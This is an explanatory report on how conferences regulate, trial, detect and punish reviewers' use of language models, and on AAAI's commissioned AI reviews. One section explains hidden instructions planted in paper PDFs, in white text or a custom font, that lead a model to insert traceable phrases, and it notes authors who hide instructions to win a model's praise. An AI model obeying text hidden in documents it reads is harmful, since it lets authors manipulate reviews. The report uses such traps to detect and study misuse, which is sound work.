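AAAI's standing policy is language-only. Reviewers may use tools to improve wording, but they may not prompt a model with any part of a paper, because the system might reveal the prompt to other users. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI itself gives papers to a model, under privacy controls that it sets, and adds a labelled AI review to the first-round human reviews. The AI review contains no ratings, reviewers see it only after submitting their own, and humans make every decision.

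### Conferences that allow disclosed use

ICLR's disclosure rule for 2026 covered even help with grammar, and it applied to area chairs as well as reviewers. The current version, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, also requires disclosure of the original assessment and the exchanges with the model, including the reviewer's input at every turn of a long conversation. Authors do not see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the review. They treat a substantial mismatch between the original assessment and the final review as misrepresentation.

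With these records, a chair can see whether an objection was already in the reviewer's notes or first appeared in the model's output. But the policy doesn't mention giving the records to the paper's area chair, who is normally the first to weigh the reviews. The policy also creates the most work for honest reviewers. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a few sentences must file two versions of the review and a transcript, while a colleague who doesn't disclose using one files only a single version. ICLR seems to accept this extra work, and even suggests that reviewers submit their unpolished text instead of using a model.

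The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, is simpler. Reviewers must state the nature and extent of their AI use on the review form, and the whole program committee can read the statement while discussing the paper. Reviewers must also check any AI analysis they rely on, and may give confidential material only to a service that protects it. QIP is one of the few venues to state openly that the disclosure should inform discussion of the review.

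STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, avoids the confidentiality problem by making all submissions for its 2027 meeting public. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives two reasons: authors should submit complete papers rather than rushed drafts, and reviewers can then use models without leaking anything. STOC still requires the authors' consent, and it holds committee members and the outside reviewers they recruit responsible for every review. Making submissions public only prevents leaks, though, and a reviewer can still hand over just as much of the judgement to a model.

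### ICML's two rules

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. While its chairs were planning the 2026 conference, some senior researchers told them that total bans were unrealistic, and others warned that reviewers were damaging peer review by handing the work to models. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two small surveys of past reviewers that helped the chairs decide. The more relevant survey went to 500 people, and 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some use. About half would have required a ban for reviews of their own papers. The chairs adopted two rules because any single rule would have alienated many people.

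Policy A banned the use of language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling or grammar checkers.

Policy B, the permissive rule, let reviewers give the paper to a model that kept their data for a limited time and did not train on it. They could ask about concepts in the paper, search for related work and polish their finished text. They could not ask for a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, key points for the review, an outline, questions for the authors or a draft. In ICML's sample workflow, the reviewer reads the paper and asks the model clarifying questions, then writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and an overall judgement without the model. The reviewer returns to the model only afterwards, to polish the wording.

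Reviewers had asked for most of what Policy B allows. About 70% of those surveyed said they were likely to use a model for polishing, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. Summaries were the next most popular use after the permitted ones, but the chairs did not allow them because they wanted to protect human assessment. Allowing polishing meant that ICML could no longer use certain detectors to catch forbidden uses, because text polished by a model can trigger them too.

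Authors and reviewers stated their preferences before the conference matched papers to reviewers. Authors either required the ban or accepted the permissive rule, and anyone who required the ban for their own paper had to be willing to review under it. The conference then gave each reviewer one rule for all their assigned papers. If authors required the ban, only reviewers under the ban could review their paper, while other papers could get reviewers under either rule.

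Support for the ban was weaker than the survey had suggested. Authors required the ban for 7,041 of 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%). Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive rule and 49.9% would accept either. The survey was very small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer it.

Even so, about 63% of ICML's reviewers worked under the ban. Reviewers who asked for the permissive rule got it, but most of those who would accept either rule were assigned the ban. The main reason is probably that each reviewer had to follow one rule for the whole batch of papers, so a single paper that required the ban put a flexible reviewer under it for all of them.

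ICML did not ask reviewers to disclose what they used a model for, and authors and area chairs could not see which rule a reviewer was following. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues stress in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the permissive rule depended on authors' consent, but that consent covered only reviewers' use of models. ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on models, so an area chair could have run the reviews through a chatbot even if the paper's author had required the ban. Of the 160 area chairs who answered a later survey, 75 had used a model, most often to polish their writing or to pull together the reviews of a paper.

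### The trial

The trial ran on the main track from 28 January to 30 April 2026. The team included the four program chairs who had introduced the two rules, so they were partly testing their own policy.

The first comparison was between papers. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive rule, the team switched a random tenth (1,686) to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive rule. Because the assignment was random, a difference in results beyond random variation should come from the rule. Some reviewers of the papers under the permissive rule were themselves under the ban, which weakens the contrast. But the results were similar whatever share of a paper's reviewers had been allowed to use a model.

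The second comparison was between reviewers of the same paper. The team took reviewers who would accept either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, and randomly put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. It then looked at the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. This comparison removes differences between papers, but it leaves out everyone who felt strongly about the rules, and those people may use models differently.

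For both comparisons, the team recorded scores, reviewers' confidence, review length and review quality. Area chairs rated the quality of each review from 0 to 6, and the team converted these ratings to a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 to adjust for chairs who rate harshly or generously.

| Result | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive rule | Same paper: permissive minus ban |
|---|---|---|---|
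| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Mean score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Mean length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The rule made almost no difference to scores, confidence or acceptance. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer in the first comparison and somewhat longer in the second.

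The acceptance result is less precise than the two percentages make it look. With 1,686 papers in the smaller group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an acceptance rate about 1.7 percentage points lower under the ban to one 2.7 points higher. A difference of two points would be nearly 500 papers at a conference of this size.

Equal averages also don't show that the same papers got in. If models led reviewers to overrate polished but shallow papers and underrate good papers with clumsy English, the conference could accept a worse set of papers without any change in acceptance rates or mean scores. To test for this, the team would need a separate measure of each paper's quality, which the trial didn't have.

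### Did the permissive rule improve reviews?

Area chairs rated reviews 0.08 points higher for papers under the permissive rule. The difference is small on a five-point range, but unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison within papers found no difference, but it was too small to rule out an effect of that size. Only 560 of the 940 papers had ratings for both kinds of reviewer, and the confidence interval ran from −0.112 to 0.097.

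Length may account for about half of the effect. Reviews that were 1,000 characters longer got ratings about 0.20 higher, so the extra 250 characters under the permissive rule would account for a gain of 0.05. When the team adjusted for length, the difference in ratings fell from 0.08 to 0.04. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS had found that evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Area chairs at ICML may therefore have given higher ratings partly because the reviews were longer.

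The rating scale also penalised reviews that looked fully machine-written, however accurate they were. ICML told area chairs to give the lowest rating, 0, to a review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated", as well as to generic and dismissive ones. The ratings measure how well the reviews met ICML's standards, but they can't show whether a model helped reviewers find more real errors.

In the survey after the conference, 76.2% of reviewers who used models said that a model had improved their reviews and 76.3% said that it had saved them time, although 12.5% said it had taken them longer. The time savings may well be real, though the trial did not measure them. The area chairs' ratings offer little support for the claimed improvement in quality.

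### A test of the rule

The trial compares reviewers who were allowed to use a model with reviewers who were not. This is different from comparing users with non-users, because some reviewers broke the rules and some who had permission didn't use a model.

In the anonymous survey, which 1,311 reviewers answered in July 2026, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model. Of those under the permissive rule, 36.5% (155 of 425) admitted at least one use that it explicitly forbade:

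- 24.2% had brainstormed feedback, questions or edge cases with a model
- 16.2% had it draft an outline or part of the review
- 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses

Many also used models in ways that the rule did not explicitly mention. For example, 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, and 22.8% had it expand their notes into full text. Either use could involve a good deal of judgement.

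The true rates may be higher. The survey left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught by hiding phrases in the papers. It also relied on volunteers, and reviewers with ICML's top award made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for the awards barely changes the rates, which become 23.3% and 35.9%, but it can't correct for people who kept quiet about what they had done. About one in ten reviewers could not or preferred not to say which rule they had been under.

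Pangram's detector classed 52.2% of the sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive rule. Some of that gap comes from reviewers choosing the rule that suited them. Among randomly assigned reviewers, the shares were 48.2% under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule. So the ban reduced machine-written reviews, but by this measure it raised the human-written share by only about 13 percentage points.

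How much a null result reveals depends on how many people changed what they did. If the rule affects scores only by changing whether reviewers use a model, and nobody uses one just because of the ban, then:

effect of the rule = share of reviewers whose use changed × effect of model use on their scores

In comparisons of scores for the same paper, the confidence interval for the rule's effect was −0.067 to 0.071 points. According to the survey, 91.5% of reviewers used a model when allowed to and 22.5% when not, so the rule changed the behaviour of about 69%. The effect of using a model would then be between roughly −0.10 and 0.10 points, which is negligible on a six-point scale. Based on the detector, the rule changed the behaviour of about 13% of reviewers, and the range widens to about half a point in either direction. An effect that large would easily matter, since it is around two-thirds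 of the standard deviation of papers' mean scores.

The true figure is probably between the two. The detector misses reviewers who used a model only to understand the paper and wrote the review themselves, so 13% is probably too low. The survey figure is probably too high, because many respondents had chosen their own rule and some under the ban won't have admitted breaking it. Kim and colleagues argue that the change in detected text makes it hard to attribute the null result simply to reviewers ignoring the rules. Their argument is fair, but it leaves a wide range of possible effects.

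The trial also provides much better evidence about some uses of AI than others. The reviewers whose behaviour changed were mostly people who follow rules, and the permissive rule let them use AI to help them understand papers and polish text. This help seems to have little effect on average scores. Reviewers who would have a model write the whole review could do so under either rule, so the comparison largely cancels out their effect, and a conference can't conclude from it that such reviews are harmless.

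### Why reviewers broke the rules

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline LLM use mostly blamed their workload, a lack of time and uncertainty about what counted as acceptable. Some were uneasy about the result. One had been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and another did not feel they fully owned the review.

The uncertainty is understandable, because Policy B let a reviewer ask a model to explain the main theorem but not to summarise the paper. The reviewer could also ask whether earlier work overlapped with the paper, but not whether a lack of originality was a weakness. In a long conversation about a paper, a model will often produce an opinion unasked, and the reviewer can't forget it. The sample workflow allows for this by having the reviewer write without the model, but by then the reviewer has already read the model's answers.

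The rules did stop many reviewers from using a model. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used one, 61.7% mentioned the policy, 22.2% wanted to keep their own judgement and responsibility, and 21.5% did not trust a model with the work. Only 12.2% said they didn't need one.

Every conference that allows models holds reviewers responsible for the reviews they submit. Among ICML reviewers who used a model, 83.7% said in a survey that they had read and checked its output very or extremely carefully, but 17.4% would not stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Reviewers who worked without a model were not asked this question and may have had similar doubts. Still, the answers suggest that a rule making reviewers responsible is not enough to ensure that they check everything.

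### What reviewers would allow

When asked what a future policy should permit if everyone obeyed it, reviewers and area chairs most supported the uses that Policy B already allows: polishing text, understanding the paper and finding related work. They were much less willing to let a model draft part of a review, identify strengths and weaknesses, or assess originality and significance. Few wanted a total ban, and at least 93.3% of each group would allow some use, including reviewers who had chosen to work without a model.

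Opinion was more divided on whether a conference should openly use a model to write reviews. Of 1,457 respondents, 31.7% wanted ICML to pilot such reviews for authors who opt in, 22.2% wanted a pilot for all submissions, 29.9% were opposed, and the rest were unsure.

Many respondents thought ICML should tackle the workload first, by assigning fewer papers to each reviewer and matching papers better to reviewers' expertise. Others wanted worked examples of what is allowed, or a secure model run by the conference and limited to approved tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers could record, for instance, that they had asked a model several questions to check whether Theorem 2 was correct. This would be less work than ICLR's transcripts, and an area chair could still see which part of the review to check again. Reviewers would have to trust that an honest answer would not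 count against them.

The survey then asked people to stop assuming that everyone would obey the rules. Many replied that no conference could enforce a rule about models, yet only 29 of the 723 who answered said this would change the policy they preferred. Some of those 29 wanted a complete ban, because they expected any permitted use to lead to reviewers having the model do the whole review. Others wanted conferences to allow broad use and judge reviewers by their reviews, because rules that nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

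## How undisclosed use is detected and punished

A conference can now prove some forbidden uses of models almost beyond doubt, but most leave no evidence that strong, so the reviewers who doubted that such rules could be enforced were partly right. ICML 2026 caught several hundred reviewers by hiding instructions for AI models in the papers it sent them. Other venues have tried AI-text detectors such as Pangram's, which can detect more kinds of use but make too many mistakes to be the only basis for a punishment.

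### How a marked manuscript works

Reviewers who want a model to write their review usually give it the paper's PDF. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that relies on this. Conference organisers add an instruction to the PDF that a model will read but a person won't notice, for example in white text on a white page. The instruction tells the model to include certain words in the review, and the organisers later search the submitted reviews for them. A more elaborate version uses a custom font that displays the instruction's characters as a harmless line about the conference.

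The organisers have to choose the words at random. If they searched for words that models favour, a reviewer who also favoured them would come under suspicion every time. One of the team's marks was an opening such as "This paper addresses the problem", drawn at random from 1,200 possibilities. Some people do write like that, but any opening a reviewer writes has at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the one drawn for that paper.

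At that rate, 10,000 honest reviews could produce about eight false matches, which is still too many for a large conference. An invented citation, made from one of 9,999 surnames and a year from 2014 to 2024, has 109,989 possibilities. In tests, it appeared in 98.6% of model-written reviews on average, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after a second model paraphrased them.

Even the citations are too few for the standard way of testing many reviews at once, which divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of reviews. To keep the overall risk at 1% across 10,000 reviews, each test would need a false-positive rate of one in a million. No citation could meet that standard, so the organisers could never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues devised a less conservative test, which produced no false positives on more than 10,000 reviews.

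ICML made accidental matches much rarer. As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain, it drew two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. They calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review by someone under the ban. Reviewers under the ban wrote about 53,000 reviews, so the risk for each review was roughly

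0.0001 / 53,000 ≈ 0.000000002

or 2 in a billion. This is higher than 1 in 14 billion because a human review can contain several of the dictionary's phrases by accident. A review with eight of them, for example, contains 28 possible pairs, which gives almost exactly the same risk.

The calculation covers only the chance that a review contains the hidden phrases by coincidence. A reviewer might also quote the phrases to warn the organisers about them, so someone at ICML read every flagged review before the conference acted.

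### What hidden phrases miss

The method works only if a model reads the marked file and its output ends up in the review. It misses reviewers who ask a model to explain the paper but write the review themselves, and those who have a model polish a draft without showing it the paper. Reviewers can delete an odd phrase or remove the hidden text, and some models don't follow the instruction. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

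Reviewers could also have learned of the method, which was public for almost the entire review period. ICML expected to catch only the most careless, such as people who uploaded the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review form. The phrases also don't show how much of a review came from the model. ICML said only that the reviewer had used a model at some point while writing the review.

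### What ICML found and did

ICML flagged and deleted 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. It had flagged more than half of the reviews by 51 of these people, so it also deleted their other reviews and removed those reviewers from the pool.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whom each paper's authors nominate from among themselves to do their share of the reviewing. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers attached to these 398 reviewers, about 2% of submissions, turning them down without completing their review. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active paper, so this penalty did not apply to them. The announcement originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and ICML corrected it on 26 March.

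Kim and colleagues report that ICML flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive rule. ICML took no action over the second group and had little basis to, since permitted uploads and polishing could have put the phrases into a review. The lower rate under the ban suggests that the ban deterred some reviewers, but the gap probably overstates its effect, because everyone who had asked to use a model was under the permissive rule.

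ICML caught fewer than 5% of the reviewers under the ban. In the later survey, which left out those already caught, 22.5% admitted using a model. Taken at face value, these figures imply that ICML caught roughly one in six of those who broke the ban.

### The dispute over punishment

ICML had warned reviewers in its *LLM Policy* that they could lose their own submissions if they departed from their assigned rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the conference to reject every paper by an author who breaks the policy, whatever the papers' merit, and to give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask for them. In practice, ICML rejected only the papers for which the offender was the designated reciprocal reviewer.

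The rejections also punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong and had little chance of preventing the offence, since confidentiality rules barred them from seeing their colleague's reviews. A student with a single submission could lose a year's work because a senior colleague broke the rules. The penalty also did not depend on severity, so one flagged review could get a paper rejected just as a whole batch could.

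ICML's main justification is reciprocity. Agarwal and colleagues explained before the conference that authors benefit when others review their papers and should give something back. If the nominated reviewer has a model write the review, the authors have not provided the human review they promised under the ban. ICML also stressed that everyone it punished had explicitly agreed to the ban. It treated the offence as a broken agreement and made no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

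Reciprocity is a good reason to withdraw a benefit from authors whose nominated reviewer didn't do the work, but a weaker reason to treat one flagged review the same as six. ACL Rolling Review's one-round ban on submitting seems fairer to colleagues because they can take it into account before they write a paper with the reviewer. However, it would be less of a deterrent to someone who didn't plan to submit again soon.

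Reactions to the punishment were mixed. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* predicted that it would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and lead them to avoid any option that bans AI. That would be a problem for a conference with two rules on AI use, because it needs reviewers for papers whose authors require the ban. Marie Soulière, who heads editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, said the case showed that researchers needed clear guidance.

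Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers who were tired of pasted-in reviews. Shah is not a neutral judge of the method's reception, having helped invent it and led its use at ICML. The conference's anonymous survey provides some independent support, since reviewers suggested banning offenders for several years or rejecting their papers. But they had low-quality or plainly machine-written reviews in mind, whereas ICML punished any use it could prove.

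### Is it fair to set a trap?

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers for its 2026 conference to enforce its ban on uploading submissions. The computer scientist Sören Auer objects in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. ICML's chairs also appeal to trust, but they mean authors' trust that reviewers will do what they agreed to do.

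Hidden text can also harm innocent authors, because reviewers may think they put it there. Some authors do hide instructions of their own to win praise from a model, and conferences treat this as misconduct. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. Auer found an instruction in a NeurIPS paper, assumed the authors had added it and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after seeing hidden text in a second paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the paper, but it can't correct those who lower their scores without asking.

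The phrases The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS papers are quite ordinary, such as "The claims of the paper". Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four of her assigned papers. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout, a match would be much weaker evidence than at ICML, where the guarantee comes from drawing a rare pair at random for each paper. NeurIPS declined to give details because they would make the method less effective, but without them reviewers can't tell how likely a false accusation is.

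### How accurate AI-text detectors are

A detector needs no hidden text and can check any review after it is written. But it has to infer who wrote the review from the wording alone, which is difficult when a person and a model both contributed.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), which Shah also co-authored, is the most thorough test of this problem. The team started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed. It had language models polish these reviews, expand their main points into new reviews, or review the same papers from scratch. Including versions reworded to evade detection, the collection came to 50,156 reviews. The team ran five detectors on it, including two commercial ones, Pangram and GPTZero, which label a text "AI", "mixed" or "human".

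The table gives the share of reviews that each commercial detector labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a person alone | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| By a person, then polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By a model, from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By a model, with extra advice on reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |
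| By a model, from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Both detectors are good at recognising fully machine-written reviews. They clearly improve on the older detectors that Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, some of which missed up to 40% of such reviews. The three free detectors in the newer test mostly measure how predictable each word is to a language model. The best of them caught only about 70% of fully machine-written reviews in the harder test, and wrongly flagged 4.6% of polished ones.

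The 3% error rate on polished reviews matters because many venues allow polishing. The risk depends on which chatbot a reviewer uses. Pangram labelled 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, a smaller open model. Grammarly, a widely used writing assistant, seems safer. Pangram did not label any of 100 reviews as "AI" after the team accepted all of Grammarly's suggestions. But when the team machine-translated reviews into another language and back into English, Pangram labelled at least 1% of them "AI". A reviewer who drafts in Chinese or German and machine-translates the draft into English could therefore face an accusation.

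### What a 1% error rate would mean

According to ICLR (2026), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or about 4.2 each. Suppose that all of them obeyed the rules and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of reviews:

76,139 × 0.01 ≈ 761 false accusations

If the detector's errors were random, they would affect about 750 people, since few reviewers would be wrongly flagged twice. If the errors depended on personal style, so that the detector flagged everything a particular person wrote, they would affect about 180 people, each accused several times. With ICML's hidden phrases, the expected number of false accusations would be about 0.00015.

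Pangram claims an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 for purely human text, which would mean about eight false accusations at ICLR. NeurIPS cites audits that put the rate below 0.1%. Saha and colleagues found no errors in their test, which is consistent with either figure because a sample of at most 3,499 reviews can't rule out a true rate just under 0.1%. None of these figures applies to human text polished with AI. If every ICLR reviewer had polished their reviews with AI, an error rate of 3.1% would produce about 2,360 false accusations.

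AI text is easier to detect in whole papers than in reviews. NeurIPS used Pangram on submissions to its 2026 position-paper track and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use. Pangram examines text in short passages, and NeurIPS looked for papers with a large share of flagged passages and also checked what authors had declared. A review of about 350 words usually fits into a single passage, so one mistake can decide the result.

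### Innocent and guilty reviewers who look alike

Reviewers can also break a polishing-only rule without meaning to. When the team gave a model the paper along with the draft, or did not tell it to preserve the content, the model sometimes added new criticisms. A generous word limit had the same effect, because models tended to write up to the limit. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished in these careless ways as "AI". Reviewers under ICML's permissive rule could easily have made these mistakes.

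Someone who wants to hide a model's work can run it through a "humaniser", a program that rewords text to evade detection. After one such program reworded fully machine-written reviews, Pangram labelled only 44.6% of them "AI", though it labelled another 48.2% "mixed". The free detectors caught none. An honest reviewer who used the same program as a precaution could be more likely to be flagged, since GPTZero labelled 3.0% of polished reviews "AI" before rewording and 65.6% afterwards.

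These results also cast doubt on Pangram's estimate that 21% of ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. Pangram gives that label to over 90% of reviews that a model expanded from a person's own points, so the 21% probably includes many whose main criticisms came from the reviewer. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that guilty reviewers can now use such published findings to blame the detector.

### ICLR's response

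According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the 21% estimate followed a complaint from Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had submitted a paper and suspected that a model had written some of its reviews. Neubig asked for help on social media, and Pangram responded by analysing all the conference's reviews.

ICLR announced its response on 19 November 2025. Because its rules allowed disclosed AI use, even a correct detector result would not prove an offence. ICLR therefore used detectors only to pick out suspicious reviews for area chairs and senior area chairs to check. It also asked authors to confidentially report reviews that contained false claims or invented references, with evidence. Reviewers who wrote very poor reviews of this kind could have their own submissions rejected.

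This approach protects innocent reviewers better than automatic punishment would, and it targets the reviews that do the most obvious damage. It does little about accurate but undisclosed model-written reviews. As models invent fewer references, chairs will also have less evidence of undisclosed use. Authors are much more likely to report a hostile review than a flattering one, so overly generous model-written reviews will tend to go unreported.

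ICLR later counted 779 desk rejections for the 2026 conference. That total covers procedural and content violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how many reviewers had their own papers rejected because of the reviews they wrote.

### Which rules a venue can enforce

Bans on uploading papers are the easiest to enforce, because if two rare phrases hidden in a paper appear in a review, that is strong evidence that a model read the file. Any journal or conference with such a ban could use marked manuscripts. Research funders could use the method too, since Rao and colleagues marked up to 89% of the reviews that models wrote of NSF grant proposals. How long the method will keep working is less certain. Several people in the ICML survey called it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models can get around it.

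A total ban is harder to enforce because it also covers uses that never involve the PDF. Saha and colleagues argue that it is still easier to enforce than a rule that allows only polishing, because any sign of AI use counts as a breach. But Pangram labelled 74.7% of polished reviews "human", so a venue that relied on it would miss most polishing. GPTZero missed only 10.5%, but it also flagged 1% of the reviews written without AI.

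Rules that allow polishing but forbid reviewers to hand over their judgement depend almost entirely on trust. A reviewer can type a few notes into a chatbot, ask what else might be wrong with the paper and submit the answer in polished prose. Neither hidden phrases nor a detector can reliably distinguish that review from one in which the chatbot only polished the reviewer's own objections. Disclosure rules have a similar weakness, because hidden phrases could expose a reviewer who declared no AI use but not one who declared polishing and had the model do more. ICLR's demand for transcripts helps only if reviewers submit the whole conversation.

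A venue can hold reviewers responsible for what their reviews say without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. An invented reference is unacceptable either way, and a chair can check a reference in a few minutes. But checking whether a plausible technical objection is wrong may take as long as reviewing the paper again.

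## Reviews that venues commission from models

When a conference or journal commissions a review from a model and labels it, readers know that a model wrote it. The venue also chooses the model, its instructions, the privacy terms and who reads the result. AAAI-26 ran the largest trial so far. Other venues have used models for smaller tasks, such as commenting on reviewers' drafts or advising authors before they submit.

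### How the AAAI-26 system worked

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the AAAI-26 review system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system took less than 24 hours to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at under $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing credits and ran the main model, GPT-5, under an agreement not to keep the papers or the output. The team split the work into stages because it found, as earlier studies had, that simply asking a model for a review gives poor results.

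The system first resampled the images in each paper's PDF to keep the file within the model's input limit, then used a text-recognition program to produce a second, structured version. GPT-5 received both versions because in early tests it had misread equations and tables when given only the PDF.

GPT-5 then made five passes over the paper, each building on the results of the ones before:

- **Story:** what problem the paper addresses, what it claims to add and whether the evidence supports the claim
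- **Presentation:** whether a researcher could easily follow it
- **Evaluations:** whether the experiments use suitable comparisons, data and statistics
- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right
- **Significance:** how the work compares with closely related research

During the evaluations and correctness passes, the model could run Python code, for example to test a formula. During the significance pass it could search the web, but the team told it to disregard preprints. This kept out unreviewed work, but the model may also have missed a paper's most recent competitors, since machine learning researchers often post preprints long before publication. The model's training data ended in September 2024, about a year before it wrote the reviews.

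After the five passes, GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. It then checked the draft against the paper, listed unsupported claims and factual problems, and revised the draft to fix them.

People checked only some of this work. The team ran 30% of the papers through the five passes and looked at the output before processing the rest. A second OpenAI model then screened the completed reviews for revealed identities, offensive language, signs of bias and missing sections, and team members read every review it flagged. The second model did not have access to the papers, so it could not tell whether a technical objection was wrong. AAAI relied on authors and committee members to notice such errors.

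In a sample of 100 of the system's reviews, containing 1,356 citations, the team found one citation error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. The team did not report checking whether the cited papers supported the points the reviews made.

### Limits on its influence

AAAI promised in its *Overview of the AI Review System* that the AI review would be clearly marked and contain no score or recommendation. Each paper still got at least two human reviews in the first phase, and the AI review did not replace any of them. Humans made every decision, and senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content.

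Conference decisions mostly follow reviewers' scores, so the AI reviews at AAAI-26, which gave no scores, could affect outcomes only by changing what people thought of a paper. In the first of AAAI's two phases, senior committee members and area chairs read the AI reviews alongside the human ones when choosing which papers to reject immediately. Only authors whose papers passed this phase could respond, so if a mistaken objection from the model contributed to an early rejection, the authors could not correct it before the decision. The same was true of human reviewers' mistakes, but each human reviewed only a few papers, whereas one systematic error in the model could affect thousands.

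AAAI also planned a less visible use of AI in the second phase, when senior committee members would receive an AI-written summary of the reviews and discussion. A summary can influence a decision without recommending anything, because a busy reader may see only the objections it includes. AAAI's survey covered the AI reviews but not these summaries.

### What authors and reviewers thought

The survey drew 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Of these, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

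AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. Their largest lead was in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), improving the presentation (0.54), improving the research design (0.49) and thoroughness (0.48). Human reviews did better on the three criteria that measured faults. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors of their own (0.22) and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Both results might simply be because AI reviews make more points, some good and some bad.

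Committee members and chairs also answered questions about what the AI review added.

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

Biswas and colleagues conclude from the first two answers that models and people have complementary strengths. The third answer suggests that the extra concerns seldom mattered much to the committee. A review can raise a real problem without changing anyone's mind if the problem is small or the reviewer already wanted to reject the paper. The 13.8% is about 200 responses, and the survey can't show whether those people changed their minds for the better.

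Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. These figures are probably too favorable, because people chose whether to answer and 57.8% said they had expected AI reviews to be useful before they saw any. Only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, who recommend decisions, so the survey provides very little evidence of how area chairs used them.

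Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because human reviews came with scores that could get a paper rejected and AI reviews did not. Authors were less positive about whether the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing.

In 320 written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Commenters also complained that the reviews dwelt on minor issues and were too long. A chair who reads a long list of weaknesses still has to decide which of them, if any, justify rejecting the paper.

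The pilot also had no control group. Every paper got an AI review, so AAAI can't tell which papers it would have accepted without the reviews.

### How many planted flaws it found

To test the system more objectively, Biswas and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, create 783 altered copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted flaw. An edit might remove an important comparison from the experiments or misinterpret the data. The full system and a model given a single prompt each reviewed every altered copy. Another model then judged whether each review had identified the planted flaw.

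| Type of flaw | Number | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
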